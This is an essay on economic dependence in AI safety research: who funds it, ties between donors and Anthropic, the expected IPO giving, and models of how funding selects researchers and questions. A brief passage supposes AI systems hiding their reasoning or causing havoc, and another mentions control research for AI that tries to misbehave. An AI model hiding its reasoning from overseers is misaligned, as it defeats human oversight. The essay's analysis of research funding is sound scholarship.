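# Economic dependence and independent thought in research communities, with AI safety as the main case

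## Who pays AI safety researchers, and what dependence means

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their makers did not intend. The field has developed largely outside universities. Many researchers work for frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so they study products their employer sells. Many others work at nonprofits that depend on grants from a few rich donors, some of whom were early investors in Anthropic. Donors, nonprofit researchers and lab staff also know one another socially, often very well.

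Critics inside and outside the field worry that this arrangement harms its collective thinking, meaning how its members together choose questions, state doubts, weigh evidence and reach a shared view. A community can do this badly even if all its members are honest and able. To judge whether money has that effect, we first need to know who pays whom, and when being paid amounts to dependence.

### When income amounts to dependence

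A researcher or organisation is economically dependent when they need income from a payer who could withdraw it and would be hard to replace. The payer may be an employer, grantmaker, donor or client.

The first test of dependence is concentration, the share of income that comes from a single payer. A charity with twenty equal funders can lose any one of them and carry on, while a charity that gets 80% of its budget from one funder would have to shrink or close if that funder left. The second test is how easily the income can be replaced. A machine-learning engineer whose whole salary comes from one company may be able to find another job within weeks, and is then less dependent than the concentration figure suggests. The third test is whether the payer cares which way the research comes out. Many payers care about a topic but not about the result, and depending on them puts the budget at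 risk without giving anyone a reason to distort a finding. Other payers fall in between. A donor who gives because AI might kill everyone may welcome either outcome of a particular experiment, but still find it hard to keep funding a group that had concluded the danger was imaginary.

The form of the income changes how the pressure works. An employer who pays wages also assigns the work and can decide what researchers may share outside the organization. A grant leaves more freedom from day to day, but it runs out on a known date, and a displeased funder can simply decline to renew it. To outsiders, that looks like any other change of priorities. Company shares don't create dependence in the strict sense once an employee owns them outright, because nobody can take them back. But they give the owner a personal interest in the company's success, which can outlast the job.

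Access dependence is the need for models, data or staff contact that only the organisation under study can grant, and it involves no money. It fails the replacement test completely, since only Anthropic can give access to an unreleased Anthropic model. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that work done without such access can feel less relevant to the people doing it. That perception may be exaggerated, as some lab employees report having little more access than academics. An evaluator (an outside organisation that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety claims) may refuse the lab's money and still need its permission to do the work.

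Friendships and shared housing also make it harder to leave a job. Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder is also the field's largest, reports that almost every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier lab. Some people in the surrounding communities live only with one another. A researcher who resigns from a lab and calls it reckless would lose the salary and might still live with people who work there. Those who would have mentioned the next vacancy or recommended the researcher to a grantmaker might work there too. Because most other employers and funders move in the same circle, a quarrel with one may spread to others. Academics also date one another, and a small field that worked almost alone for nearly a decade was likely to become close-knit. Transformer's sources mostly said that people handle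 these ties in good faith.

People in AI safety also move between labs, philanthropy and evaluation groups. In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, published an open letter asking labs to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, checked the members' websites and found names recurring across boards and staff lists. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, had earlier been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and then AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. A career like that is evidence of acquaintance and perhaps of loyalty, but it does not show that anyone gives orders. Bak-Coleman is also a hostile source, who dismisses the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity as a crank idea.

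### The payers in late 2026

Grant databases do not record what frontier labs spend on their own safety teams, which may well be the largest source of funding for AI safety research. Even a lab researcher who could easily find another industry job may have no comparable offer outside industry. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Anthropic accepts the value of financial independence at the top of the company, though its safety staff do not have it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested trustees" with general authority to elect a majority of the board.

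Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest grantmaker in AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

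Most of this money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has given away more than $5 billion and has no staff of its own. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* says the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, over twice the 2024 figure, but that sum covers every cause Coefficient supports, including global health.

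The table lists Coefficient and five other funders of AI safety. The figures for the other five are rough because they are based on public statements and part-year totals.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who or what stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | about $350 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
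| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35 million | $20–40 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30 million | about $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Schmidt Sciences | about $10 million | about $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | about $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |

On these numbers, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the six funders' money in 2025 and will supply about 57% in 2026. Some money may appear twice, where one funder gives through another, and the table omits several small funds. If Coefficient's share does fall, much of the drop will be due to a foundation whose wealth consists of shares in a frontier lab.

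Coefficient's grants look harder to replace than one would expect from the percentages alone. Its grantmakers have recommended more than $70 million over two years, or more than $35 million a year, for Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they try to misbehave. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about as much in total in 2025 as Redwood's yearly amount. If Coefficient withdrew, a fund of that size could replace its support for Redwood only by ending all its other grants. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, has a $68 million renewal from Coefficient over three years, more than double what it received from Coefficient in the previous four. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is starting with $160 million from Coefficient, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made.

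Other nonprofits have spread their income more widely. The research nonprofit FAR.AI's January 2026 announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters. How well this protects a nonprofit against losing a funder depends on each funder's share. If one of four funders provides nine-tenths of the budget, the organisation could not survive on what the other three give.

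Governments also pay safety researchers, including those at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their salaries do not depend on a donor's opinion or a company's share price, but a minister can cut them, and the researchers still need the labs' cooperation to examine unreleased models. US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend), which is one reason the nonprofits turned to private donors. A public salary also does not remove researchers from the field's social circle. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer describes as head of safety at the US centre, used to work at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit from which the evaluator METR grew, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient.

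### Ties between the funders and Anthropic

Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) excerpts a New York Times article reporting that their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The public therefore cannot tell whether Good Ventures holds the shares or whether the proceeds will fund safety research. The transfer ends the couple's private gain, but if the nonprofit sells the shares and gives the money away, its grantees will still benefit when Anthropic does well. Despite the investment, Moskovitz has said publicly that "Anthropic and everyone else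 on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

Tallinn openly invests in AI companies and spends the proceeds on AI safety. Tallinn reasons that prominent AI founders can raise money with or without such investors, and that rapid progress in AI makes Tallinn richer when the philanthropy is most needed. This is a sensible hedge, but it has the odd effect that grantees have more money to scrutinise AI companies when those companies prosper. Still, Tallinn's stated funding priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, so the investments have not stopped Tallinn from backing measures that could cost AI companies money.

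The closest personal link is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that he had joined Anthropic's technical staff that January. He then led the rewriting of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main statement of how it will manage dangerous capabilities. The new version appeared in February 2026. Karnofsky has declined to say how much Anthropic stock his wife owns, and has written that he did not mean to deny that the conflict of interest affects his views. He has also said that he would pause AI development if the choice were his, and that the policies he argues for would, if anything, reduce the value of the shares.

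### The money expected from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and trading began the next day. The giving that may follow could dwarf everything in the table. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes the main channels:

- The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they bind nobody in law.
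- About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a share donation programme. They have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, and the company matches the gifts, three shares for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer staff. At $95 a share the match would add roughly $53 billion.
- Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns. It has set no timetable for paying the money out.

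All three sums rise and fall with the share price. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. By late October the figure was nearly $80 billion (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), and the listing added another $32 billion within a month. Little of this money is available yet, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November.

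No one knows what share of the money will go to AI safety. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that global health and animal welfare charities are preparing for it too. But even a small share would be enough to change the field. One percent of the founders' pledge is $1.1 billion, about what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in its biggest year. Karnofsky has said that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might one day review the company's safety claims. Evaluators have different rules about accepting such gifts.

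An organisation can come to depend on money before it arrives. Coefficient says it is enlarging its grantees now partly so that they can make good use of a coming wave of new donations, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties that wave to the stock market listings of AI companies. A nonprofit that doubles its staff in 2026 will still have to pay them in 2029, and its director can already guess that the money may come from these new donors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, nonprofits in the field lost grants they had counted on from its Future Fund. A fall in AI share prices would be enough to leave the new posts unfunded, even without a repeat of FTX's fraud, which is unlikely because Anthropic has real products and revenue.

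### What it would mean for thinking to degrade

The claim that dependence degrades a community's thinking is testable only if it predicts something observable. The community might study fewer questions. One can check this by listing the problems that researchers and informed outsiders consider important and seeing which of them have staff and money. People might also keep their doubts to themselves, which would show up as a gap between what they say under their own names and what they say anonymously, or between the views they express in a job and those they publish after leaving it. Finally, the community's shared conclusions might become less accurate. One can check this where it has made forecasts that can be scored against events, or published results that others can try to repeat.

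A research community can do well on one measure of independent thought and badly on another. A field that studies five questions where it might have studied fifty could still get the five right, and a lab's staff may argue freely in the office but publish very little of the argument. For each measure, the useful comparison is with what the same researchers would do if someone else paid them. Comparing today's field with an imaginary one that needs no money proves little, because without Coefficient's grants nobody would be working on many of the questions now under study.

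## The argument that dependence narrows a community's thinking

People often come to believe what suits whoever pays them. To get from there to a conclusion about a whole community, the argument needs four premises:

1. Payers have preferences about what researchers study or conclude, or researchers think they do.
2. Researchers respond to those preferences, knowingly or not.
3. The responses point the same way, so they add up instead of cancelling out.
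4. Nobody outside the community corrects the result.

If all four hold, the community will reason less well than the same people would with other sources of income. If one fails, the harm is probably small. For example, researchers who lean towards different payers will catch one another's mistakes, and a community that leans one way will do little lasting damage if outsiders soon correct its mistakes.

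### Earlier versions of the idea

In *Science as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) compared how academic careers began in Germany and the United States. A German scholar usually started as a Privatdozent, an unsalaried lecturer who lived on students' fees, chose his own topics and could not be dismissed. American universities employed beginners as assistants on a small fixed salary and could dismiss them. The German system offered more freedom, but only to people who could afford years of insecurity. Weber expected Germany to move towards the American model, because large institutes of medicine and natural science needed equipment that no scholar could own. An assistant at such an institute depended on its head much as a factory worker depends on management. AI researchers who need a lab's computers and unreleased models are in a similar position.

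Weber also saw that even a conscientious professor could narrow a field, because he was likely to prefer his own pupils for posts. Weber therefore required his pupils to qualify at another university, but one such university turned away one of his best because nobody there believed that this rule was why the pupil had applied.

The American novelist Upton Sinclair made the best-known remark on the subject. During his 1934 campaign for governor of California, he told audiences that it is hard to make a man understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it. He was describing something worse than lying, because a liar knows the truth and might admit it later, while the man in Sinclair's remark never understands it.

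The sociologist Robert Merton asked how science could work if scientists can be greedy or vain. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) lists four norms that scientists feel bound by, including disinterestedness. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, stresses that Merton meant disinterestedness as a feature of institutions, not a personal virtue. Merton wrote that science has a "distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives". Science can work despite greed and vanity, provided that its institutions keep them in check. On this view, money does the most harm when the payer also controls those institutions.

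Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of science*, held that scientists need no central authority to direct them. Each chooses the next problem in light of what the others have found, which Polanyi called "coordination by mutual adjustment of independent initiatives". This works only if the initiatives are independent. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but would moderate his conclusions.

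Richard Whitley, a sociologist of organisations, pointed out in 1984 that scientists depend on one another as well as on funders. They need colleagues' results and methods to do competent work, and they need to persuade colleagues that their research problems matter to earn a reputation. Both needs grow when a few people control the equipment, jobs and journals. A researcher in such a field might conform even if no funder had an opinion, because the same few colleagues decide what counts as important.

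### What payers want, and what researchers think they want

Many people who pay for research would deny that they have a preferred answer, and some have acted accordingly. Moskovitz, for example, invested in Anthropic but has still called on it to slow down. Polanyi argued that people can be paid and remain independent. In an analogy quoted by the philosopher of science Márta Fehér, he said that a king appoints and pays judges, yet they stay independent "so long as the King is under the law". He thought the state could support scholarship in the same way.

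The analogy depends on that last condition. Judges can rule against the government because the law protects their posts and salaries when they do, but no law obliges a donor to renew a grant. Researchers have to guess what would put renewal at risk, and even wrong guesses can narrow a field's thinking.

A possible example comes from the argument over *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI. The essay appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. One commenter described junior researchers who had taken up AI control. Small grants and training programmes pushed them to start building experiments by about their third day, when they might have done better to spend six weeks reading about why anyone was doing this work. Perhaps they feared that a mentor or grantmaker would react badly if they asked for time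 to read. The commenter guessed that the reaction would have been better than they expected, in which case they gave up the reading to satisfy a preference that nobody held.

Funders can clear up a misunderstanding like this more easily than they can remove a real conflict of interest. But any funder can say it welcomes criticism, so researchers will learn more from whether it renews the grant of someone who has embarrassed it.

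### Agreement that came before the money

Funders favour people whose views make sense to them. Coefficient's grantees tend to agree with Coefficient, but the agreement may have come first and attracted the money. Similarly, people who think that building frontier models is reckless seldom apply to build them, so the fact that Anthropic's employees mostly approve of Anthropic is weak evidence that their salaries influence their views.

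This is a good objection to Sinclair's version of the argument, in which the salary changes what a person can understand, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that the community's thinking narrows. If a funder supports only people who already agree with it, the others leave or never join, and the range of views shrinks even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers have also studied this effect with formal models. Whether it is bad depends on why the funder and the grantees agree. Astronomers all reject astrology, and a funder loses nothing by supporting only astronomers who do. In AI safety, able people still disagree about how large the danger is and what would reduce it, so a funder has much less reason to be confident that the people it leaves out are wrong.

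Testing whether dependence also changes minds requires comparing what the same person says or does under different pressures. Ngo gives one small example. He returned to a post by Adam Shimi, one of the few posts before ChatGPT to discuss the community's lack of criticism of AI companies, and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was scared that the community would alienate OpenAI, and he now calls his past self "sycophantic". This is weak evidence, since it relies on one man's memory of his own motives. Still, he had no obvious reason to invent something so embarrassing, and it is hard to explain by selection alone, because the vote and the later judgment of it were both Ngo's.

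Critics who take no money from AI safety have motives too. They may want readers or a reputation for courage, and those who left a lab unhappily may bear a grudge. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, pointed out in a comment on the essay that part of Ngo's audience comes from his having worked at two famous labs. Whether someone is paid doesn't settle whether their opinion is impartial. But a community doesn't need impartial members if their motives differ enough that some have reason to look for what others would rather miss.

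### When the responses add up

Motives in AI safety appear to differ. Anthropic employs thousands of people who disagree about many things, including its safety policy. If some researchers adjust their views slightly to please a cautious donor and others do so to please an ambitious employer, some of the bias will cancel out.

How much of this cancels out depends on how far researchers rely on the same payers. A nonprofit researcher may hope for a grant from Coefficient this year, a job at a lab in two years and a donation from lab employees after that. It is then prudent to offend none of them, and a hundred people who each work this out alone will avoid the same topics, even if they don't agree about everything. Reputation, as Whitley describes it, adds to the pressure because the colleagues who judge whether a problem is important have the same future payers in mind.

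A small field also has good reasons to coordinate. Polanyi imagined scientists working in complete isolation and concluded that they would soon run out of worthwhile problems. The commenter who worried about junior researchers thought that AI safety has too little leadership. In the commenter's view, nobody sets a strategy, so juniors copy whatever the most admired people are working on without knowing the reasons for it, and some waste their time. The commenter described an alternative in which Redwood, METR, Epoch AI, FAR.AI and several other groups merge into one organisation. A single boss would allocate its money and staff and decide matters such as how adversarial to be towards the labs. The commenter was not sure that this would be better.

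If the commenter is right, some of the field's conformity comes from imitation and would survive a change of funders, which weakens the case against dependence. But the proposed cure mixes agreement about what to work on with agreement about what is true, which Merton kept apart. He wrote that a nation's culture may lead its scientists to work on some problems and overlook others, but does not determine whether their findings are valid. A funder or a boss can likewise put fifty people on one problem and still leave them free to report that the approach has failed. The merged organisation would find it difficult to leave them that freedom, because it would set the policy towards the labs and also employ many of the people whose results might show that the policy was a mistake.

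### Correction from outside

Merton was confident that science eventually corrects itself. He argued that a Nazi decree could not invalidate the Haber process, a way of producing ammonia invented by a Jewish-born chemist, and that competing claims are settled "sooner or later" by standards that apply to everyone. AI safety has many outsiders who might speed up that correction, including academics, journalists, governments and people who think the whole field is mistaken.

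For some claims in AI safety, it is enough that errors are corrected eventually. If a lab reports that a training method makes models more honest, other researchers can try the method. But the field's main concern is a catastrophe that has not happened, so researchers cannot yet learn from experience whose estimate of the danger is right, and a correction that arrived with the catastrophe would be too late to help. For now, they must rely mostly on one another's judgement.

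Outsiders also lack resources. Transformer reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university department can match. Some academics don't want to engage with the field anyway. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares their suspicion of it to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Academics who feel this way are more likely to ignore the field's mistakes than to correct them. Students are much keener, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Some of them will bring fresh criticism, but many will learn the field's assumptions from their mentors.

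Outsiders can correct only the research they can read, and Merton counted secrecy as the opposite of a scientific norm. The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to check, said in a comment on Ngo's essay that they now publish less than before. Some of the work, the leader wrote, is too dull to write up, some involves confidential details of how Anthropic trains its models, and some would make rivals' products more valuable, so publishing it would mean a fight with colleagues who care more about the commercial race. The leader also thought that labs should have to spend substantial computing power on research that they publish.

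### An effect that nobody has to intend

In spring 2026 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum applied the argument to the donations expected from Anthropic's staff. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and much of the money for AI safety comes from it. The essay describes a loop that nobody planned and in which each step is sincere. The movement named AI safety a top cause, which drew its members into AI companies. Some of those companies grew enormously valuable and made the members rich. The members will now give money through channels the movement built to nonprofits, some of which evaluate the companies.

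The writer calls this a "Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander's name for traps in which competition drives everyone towards an outcome none of them wants. The writer admits the name fits badly, because donors and nonprofits are cooperating. The comparison with medicine is better. A research institute that depends on a drug company has a problem even if the drug is good and the researchers are honest, because the institute has become less able to report that a drug doesn't work. In the writer's view, a funder has captured an organisation once the organisation becomes less able to report bad news, even if it has had none to report so far.

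That definition explains why good intentions are not enough, but it also makes capture hard to observe, because an ability that nobody has needed to use leaves no evidence. The writer therefore predicted that, over the next five years, money from Anthropic shares would grow to more than 40% of the income of AI safety nonprofits, and that organisations calling for binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the rest. The writer would admit being wrong if most of the money came from outside the industry and research led to binding limits on Anthropic.

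Only the prediction about growth bears on how people think. A rise in Anthropic's share of income would show that income had become concentrated, which the argument already assumes. Slow growth among groups that want binding limits would be stronger evidence, but funders might also give these groups less because their work was weaker or because campaigning needs less money than experiments. Ruling out these explanations would require comparing groups that do similar work equally well but differ in how much their conclusions threaten the donors.

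One reader thought that hiring explained the effect better than any later drift in employees' views, because believers had built Anthropic, and the writer conceded the point. The same reader added that in any dispute within the movement, the side that the outside world rewards with money and status gains power, and only persuasion holds it back. Another reader objected to calling Anthropic trapped, arguing that it chooses to build frontier models and that blaming incentives excuses it. The writer replied that the worry about funding is the same either way. That is true for the evaluators, but the distinction matters more to someone deciding what to change, because a company that is free to choose can respond to criticism, while a trapped one needs rules that also bind its competitors.

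### Ngo's account of the field's mistakes

Ngo is more willing to name individuals. His essay describes how researchers who set out to make AI safe ended up speeding its development, and he blames two failings that made each other worse. The first was that researchers justified their projects by the good consequences they expected. Since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, they could usually find an argument for whichever project also brought them money, prestige or closeness to power. The second was that their colleagues were too afraid of criticising powerful people, and too attached to assuming good faith, to point this out.

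The "overhang" argument is an example of this narrowing. Suppose that AI algorithms improve slowly while computer chips keep getting better and more plentiful. When the algorithms catch up, AI could advance dangerously fast, so it may be safer to improve them now and use up the easy gains. But this holds only if something else, such as the supply of chips, will limit progress later. Otherwise, faster progress now means that powerful AI arrives sooner. Ngo found people using the argument to defend faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used it too. Ngo remembers avoiding the thought that Altman might not mean it, until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would loosen the limit the argument relied on.

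Ngo argues that people who keep achieving the opposite of their stated aims cannot be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that fails to hold them to account. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. He thinks many people find this problem hard to face because they want to remain in "existing networks of power, money, and ideological security". He hopes that a few will become emotionally, socially and financially independent enough to think clearly about what went wrong. He believes the mistakes continue. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to his previous post, quotes a list of them that includes trusting Anthropic too much, as the community once trusted OpenAI.

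Several readers of that previous post, which has the same main title, explained the history without mentioning money. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the forum, thinks people are very bad at strategy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Ngo treats more kindly than the labs, planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Another reader suggested that AI's capabilities were much easier to advance than its safety, so anyone who drew attention to powerful AI was bound to speed it up. If bad strategy were the only cause, the errors should go in all directions, whereas dependence should produce errors that suit whoever provides the money. Most of Ngo's examples suit the labs, but he chose them to make his case, and nobody has drawn up a fuller list.

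The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team conceded that the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect", but doubted that alignment research had done more harm than good, since today's AI systems could have been worse, for instance by hiding their reasoning or causing far more havoc. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably judge what would have happened without the research, and that he cares more about how much people rationalise. Without such a judgement, he can argue that the researchers' reasoning was suspiciously convenient, but he cannot show that it led them to the wrong decision.

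### Courage or better incentives

Kulveit accepts much of this diagnosis but doubts the proposed solution. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed how language models lacked a scratchpad to think in and what would make them better at acting on their own. These ideas looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and worked on theory instead. It got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo's favourite examples of integrity include Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and later warned the public about AI. Kulveit observes that someone with even better judgement would never have joined OpenAI, and hardly anyone would have heard of them.

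John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that this missed the obvious point. He could probably earn ten times his income by making AI more capable, but he sees no great sacrifice in turning the money down because he would much rather not die. Kulveit replied that most people never face the choice in that form, because their beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful. Clever people just find cleverer justifications. Those who resist often do so by letting the fear of doom override all their other desires, which Kulveit considers unhealthy and bad for conceptual research. He would rather change the incentives than ask people to sacrifice themselves.

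Wentworth agrees that this describes most people. He says he has learned to notice the pull of status and treat it as a trap, since following it mostly teaches people to conform. He thinks others could learn this in principle, though in practice they seem to need a bad experience first.

The disagreement is partly about numbers. Kulveit knows perhaps some tens of people who can weigh such choices sensibly. Ngo says that he wants to improve the best of the field rather than its average, and that a small community which honours restraint could quickly gain influence, as the early LessWrong community did. A few dozen independent people may well be enough to produce good criticism, but not to make everyone else act on it, because the researchers who would have to change course still need their salaries. Even if secure income does not make people idle, as Adam Smith feared it would, somebody has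 to provide it. Ngo acknowledges that he has money and prestige from his time at OpenAI, and that this should make people more sceptical of his advice.

ACS found money easier to raise in 2026 and is now growing, but Kulveit still finds it hard to see how anyone can reward a group for what it chose not to do. One reader suggested that researchers who hold back a dangerous idea could post a hash of it, a short code computed from the text that would later prove they had written it. Another had considered this but gave up, because proving that an idea was any good would take a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, for something its author never meant to use.

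## How funding selects people and questions

Kulveit's group in Prague acted on its own judgement in 2023 and then had trouble keeping its staff. If it had closed, AI safety would have lost a point of view even though no one had changed their mind. A simple calculation shows how much such losses can change the balance of opinion in a field.

Suppose 50 researchers follow approach A, 50 follow approach B, and all of them live on grants. In each round the funder renews 90% of the grants for A and 70% of those for B, and anyone who loses a grant leaves. After five rounds, about 30 of the A researchers and 8 of the B researchers remain, so A's share of the field has risen from 50% to 78%. Funding can produce this shift without influencing the views of any of the 38 researchers who remain.

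The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, each round, and after ten rounds A has more than 92% of the field. Real fields also recruit. If newcomers replace those who leave and learn their approach from whoever is already there, the field stays at 100 people but A's share grows just as fast. If newcomers always split evenly between A and B, A's share grows more slowly, reaching 67% after five rounds and leveling off at 75%.

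B may win fewer renewals simply because it takes longer to produce papers and so has less to show at renewal time. In AI safety, theory could lose ground to quick experiments this way, even if the funder valued both equally. The shift is harmless if A wins more renewals because it works and B doesn't. Somebody has to judge the research itself to know whether that is so, because it can't be determined from renewal rates.

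### Industrial selection

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, the philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017) describe a case in which this kind of selection probably contributed to many deaths. Some cardiologists expected drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, to save lives, because arrhythmias set off most heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could also make arrhythmias worse. His colleagues treated only high-risk patients and judged the drugs by how many patients died. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more enthusiastic about the drugs and measured whether they suppressed arrhythmias. Measuring suppression took days or weeks, while measuring survival took years and cost far more.

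Companies that made heart-rhythm drugs worked with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began stricter tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth recommended much the same methods before and after taking industry money, but that money paid for many studies, and researchers who published so much later wrote textbooks and sat on the US drug regulator's advisory panels. During the 1980s, even cardiologists without industry funding came to judge the drugs by a quick measure, whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

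A sceptic could still suspect that the money had unconsciously influenced Morganroth. Holman and Bruner therefore adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman to build a computer simulation in which funding cannot affect anyone's reasoning. Twenty simulated researchers compare option A, giving no drug, with option B, giving the drug. The right answer is A, because it succeeds 50% of the time and B succeeds 45% of the time.

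The researchers differ in how many trials they run per round, from 50 to 100 at the start, and in their methods. A method can flatter an option, as counting suppressed arrhythmias flattered the heart drugs. For each researcher, the simulation draws the success rate they will observe for A from a bell curve centred on 50%, and the rate for B from one centred on 45%. The variance of these curves, σ², measures how much methods differ across the community. Each round then has four steps:

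1. Each researcher tests whichever option they currently believe is better.
2. Researchers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. In Zollman's version, a researcher's belief about an option consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and their estimate of its success rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *s* successes in *n* trials, the estimate becomes (*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).
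3. The company funds every researcher whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a threshold *T*. With *T* at 0.03, that means everyone who would see the drug succeed more than 48% of the time. Each of them can now run *F* extra trials per round.
4. With a probability of 2%, one researcher leaves. The replacement starts with random beliefs but copies the method of an existing researcher. The chance of copying any particular researcher equals that researcher's share of all the trials.

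Funding affects only how much evidence each method produces and who trains the newcomers. It plays no part in the updating rule, so nobody believes anything because of who paid them. Suppose each of the twenty researchers runs 75 trials, and the company then pays for five of them to run 100 more each. Those five are still a quarter of the community, but they now run 44% of the trials and have a 44% chance of training the next newcomer.

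Even without the company, the community settled on the wrong option more often as its methods became more varied. Company funding made such errors more common, and the effect grew with the amount of funding. When everyone used the same method, the company had no effect, because no researcher's method favored the drug enough to qualify for funding. Holman and Bruner conclude that industrial selection requires a community with varied methods, a system that gives influence to productive researchers, and a funder that can choose whom to support.

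The simulation's result also depends on researchers taking one another's data at face value. They never ask why the drug looks better in some laboratories than in others. A community that did ask could discount the methods that favor the drug. Cardiologists eventually ran the trial that settled the matter, with several industry-funded researchers in leading roles, but by then doctors had been prescribing the drugs for years.

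Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) object in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* that no real company knows in advance how much each scientist's method will favor its product. In their model, the company has to learn this by funding scientists and seeing what they report. It starts with no information about 100 scientists, makes half its choices at random, and becomes more likely to fund those who have given it favorable results. Over 400 rounds, the company could still often keep the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and this was easier the more their methods varied. The result complicates the case for diversity as a protection against bias, which some philosophers recommend, because a varied community gives a selective funder more to choose from.

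Holman and Bruner found that adding public money can make matters worse. In their model, a public agency funds anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. Company money helped the researchers the company favoured pass that threshold, so they received public money as well. The community did much better when the agency didn't count trials the company had paid for. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out that a real agency would find this hard, since researchers often fail to disclose who funded them.

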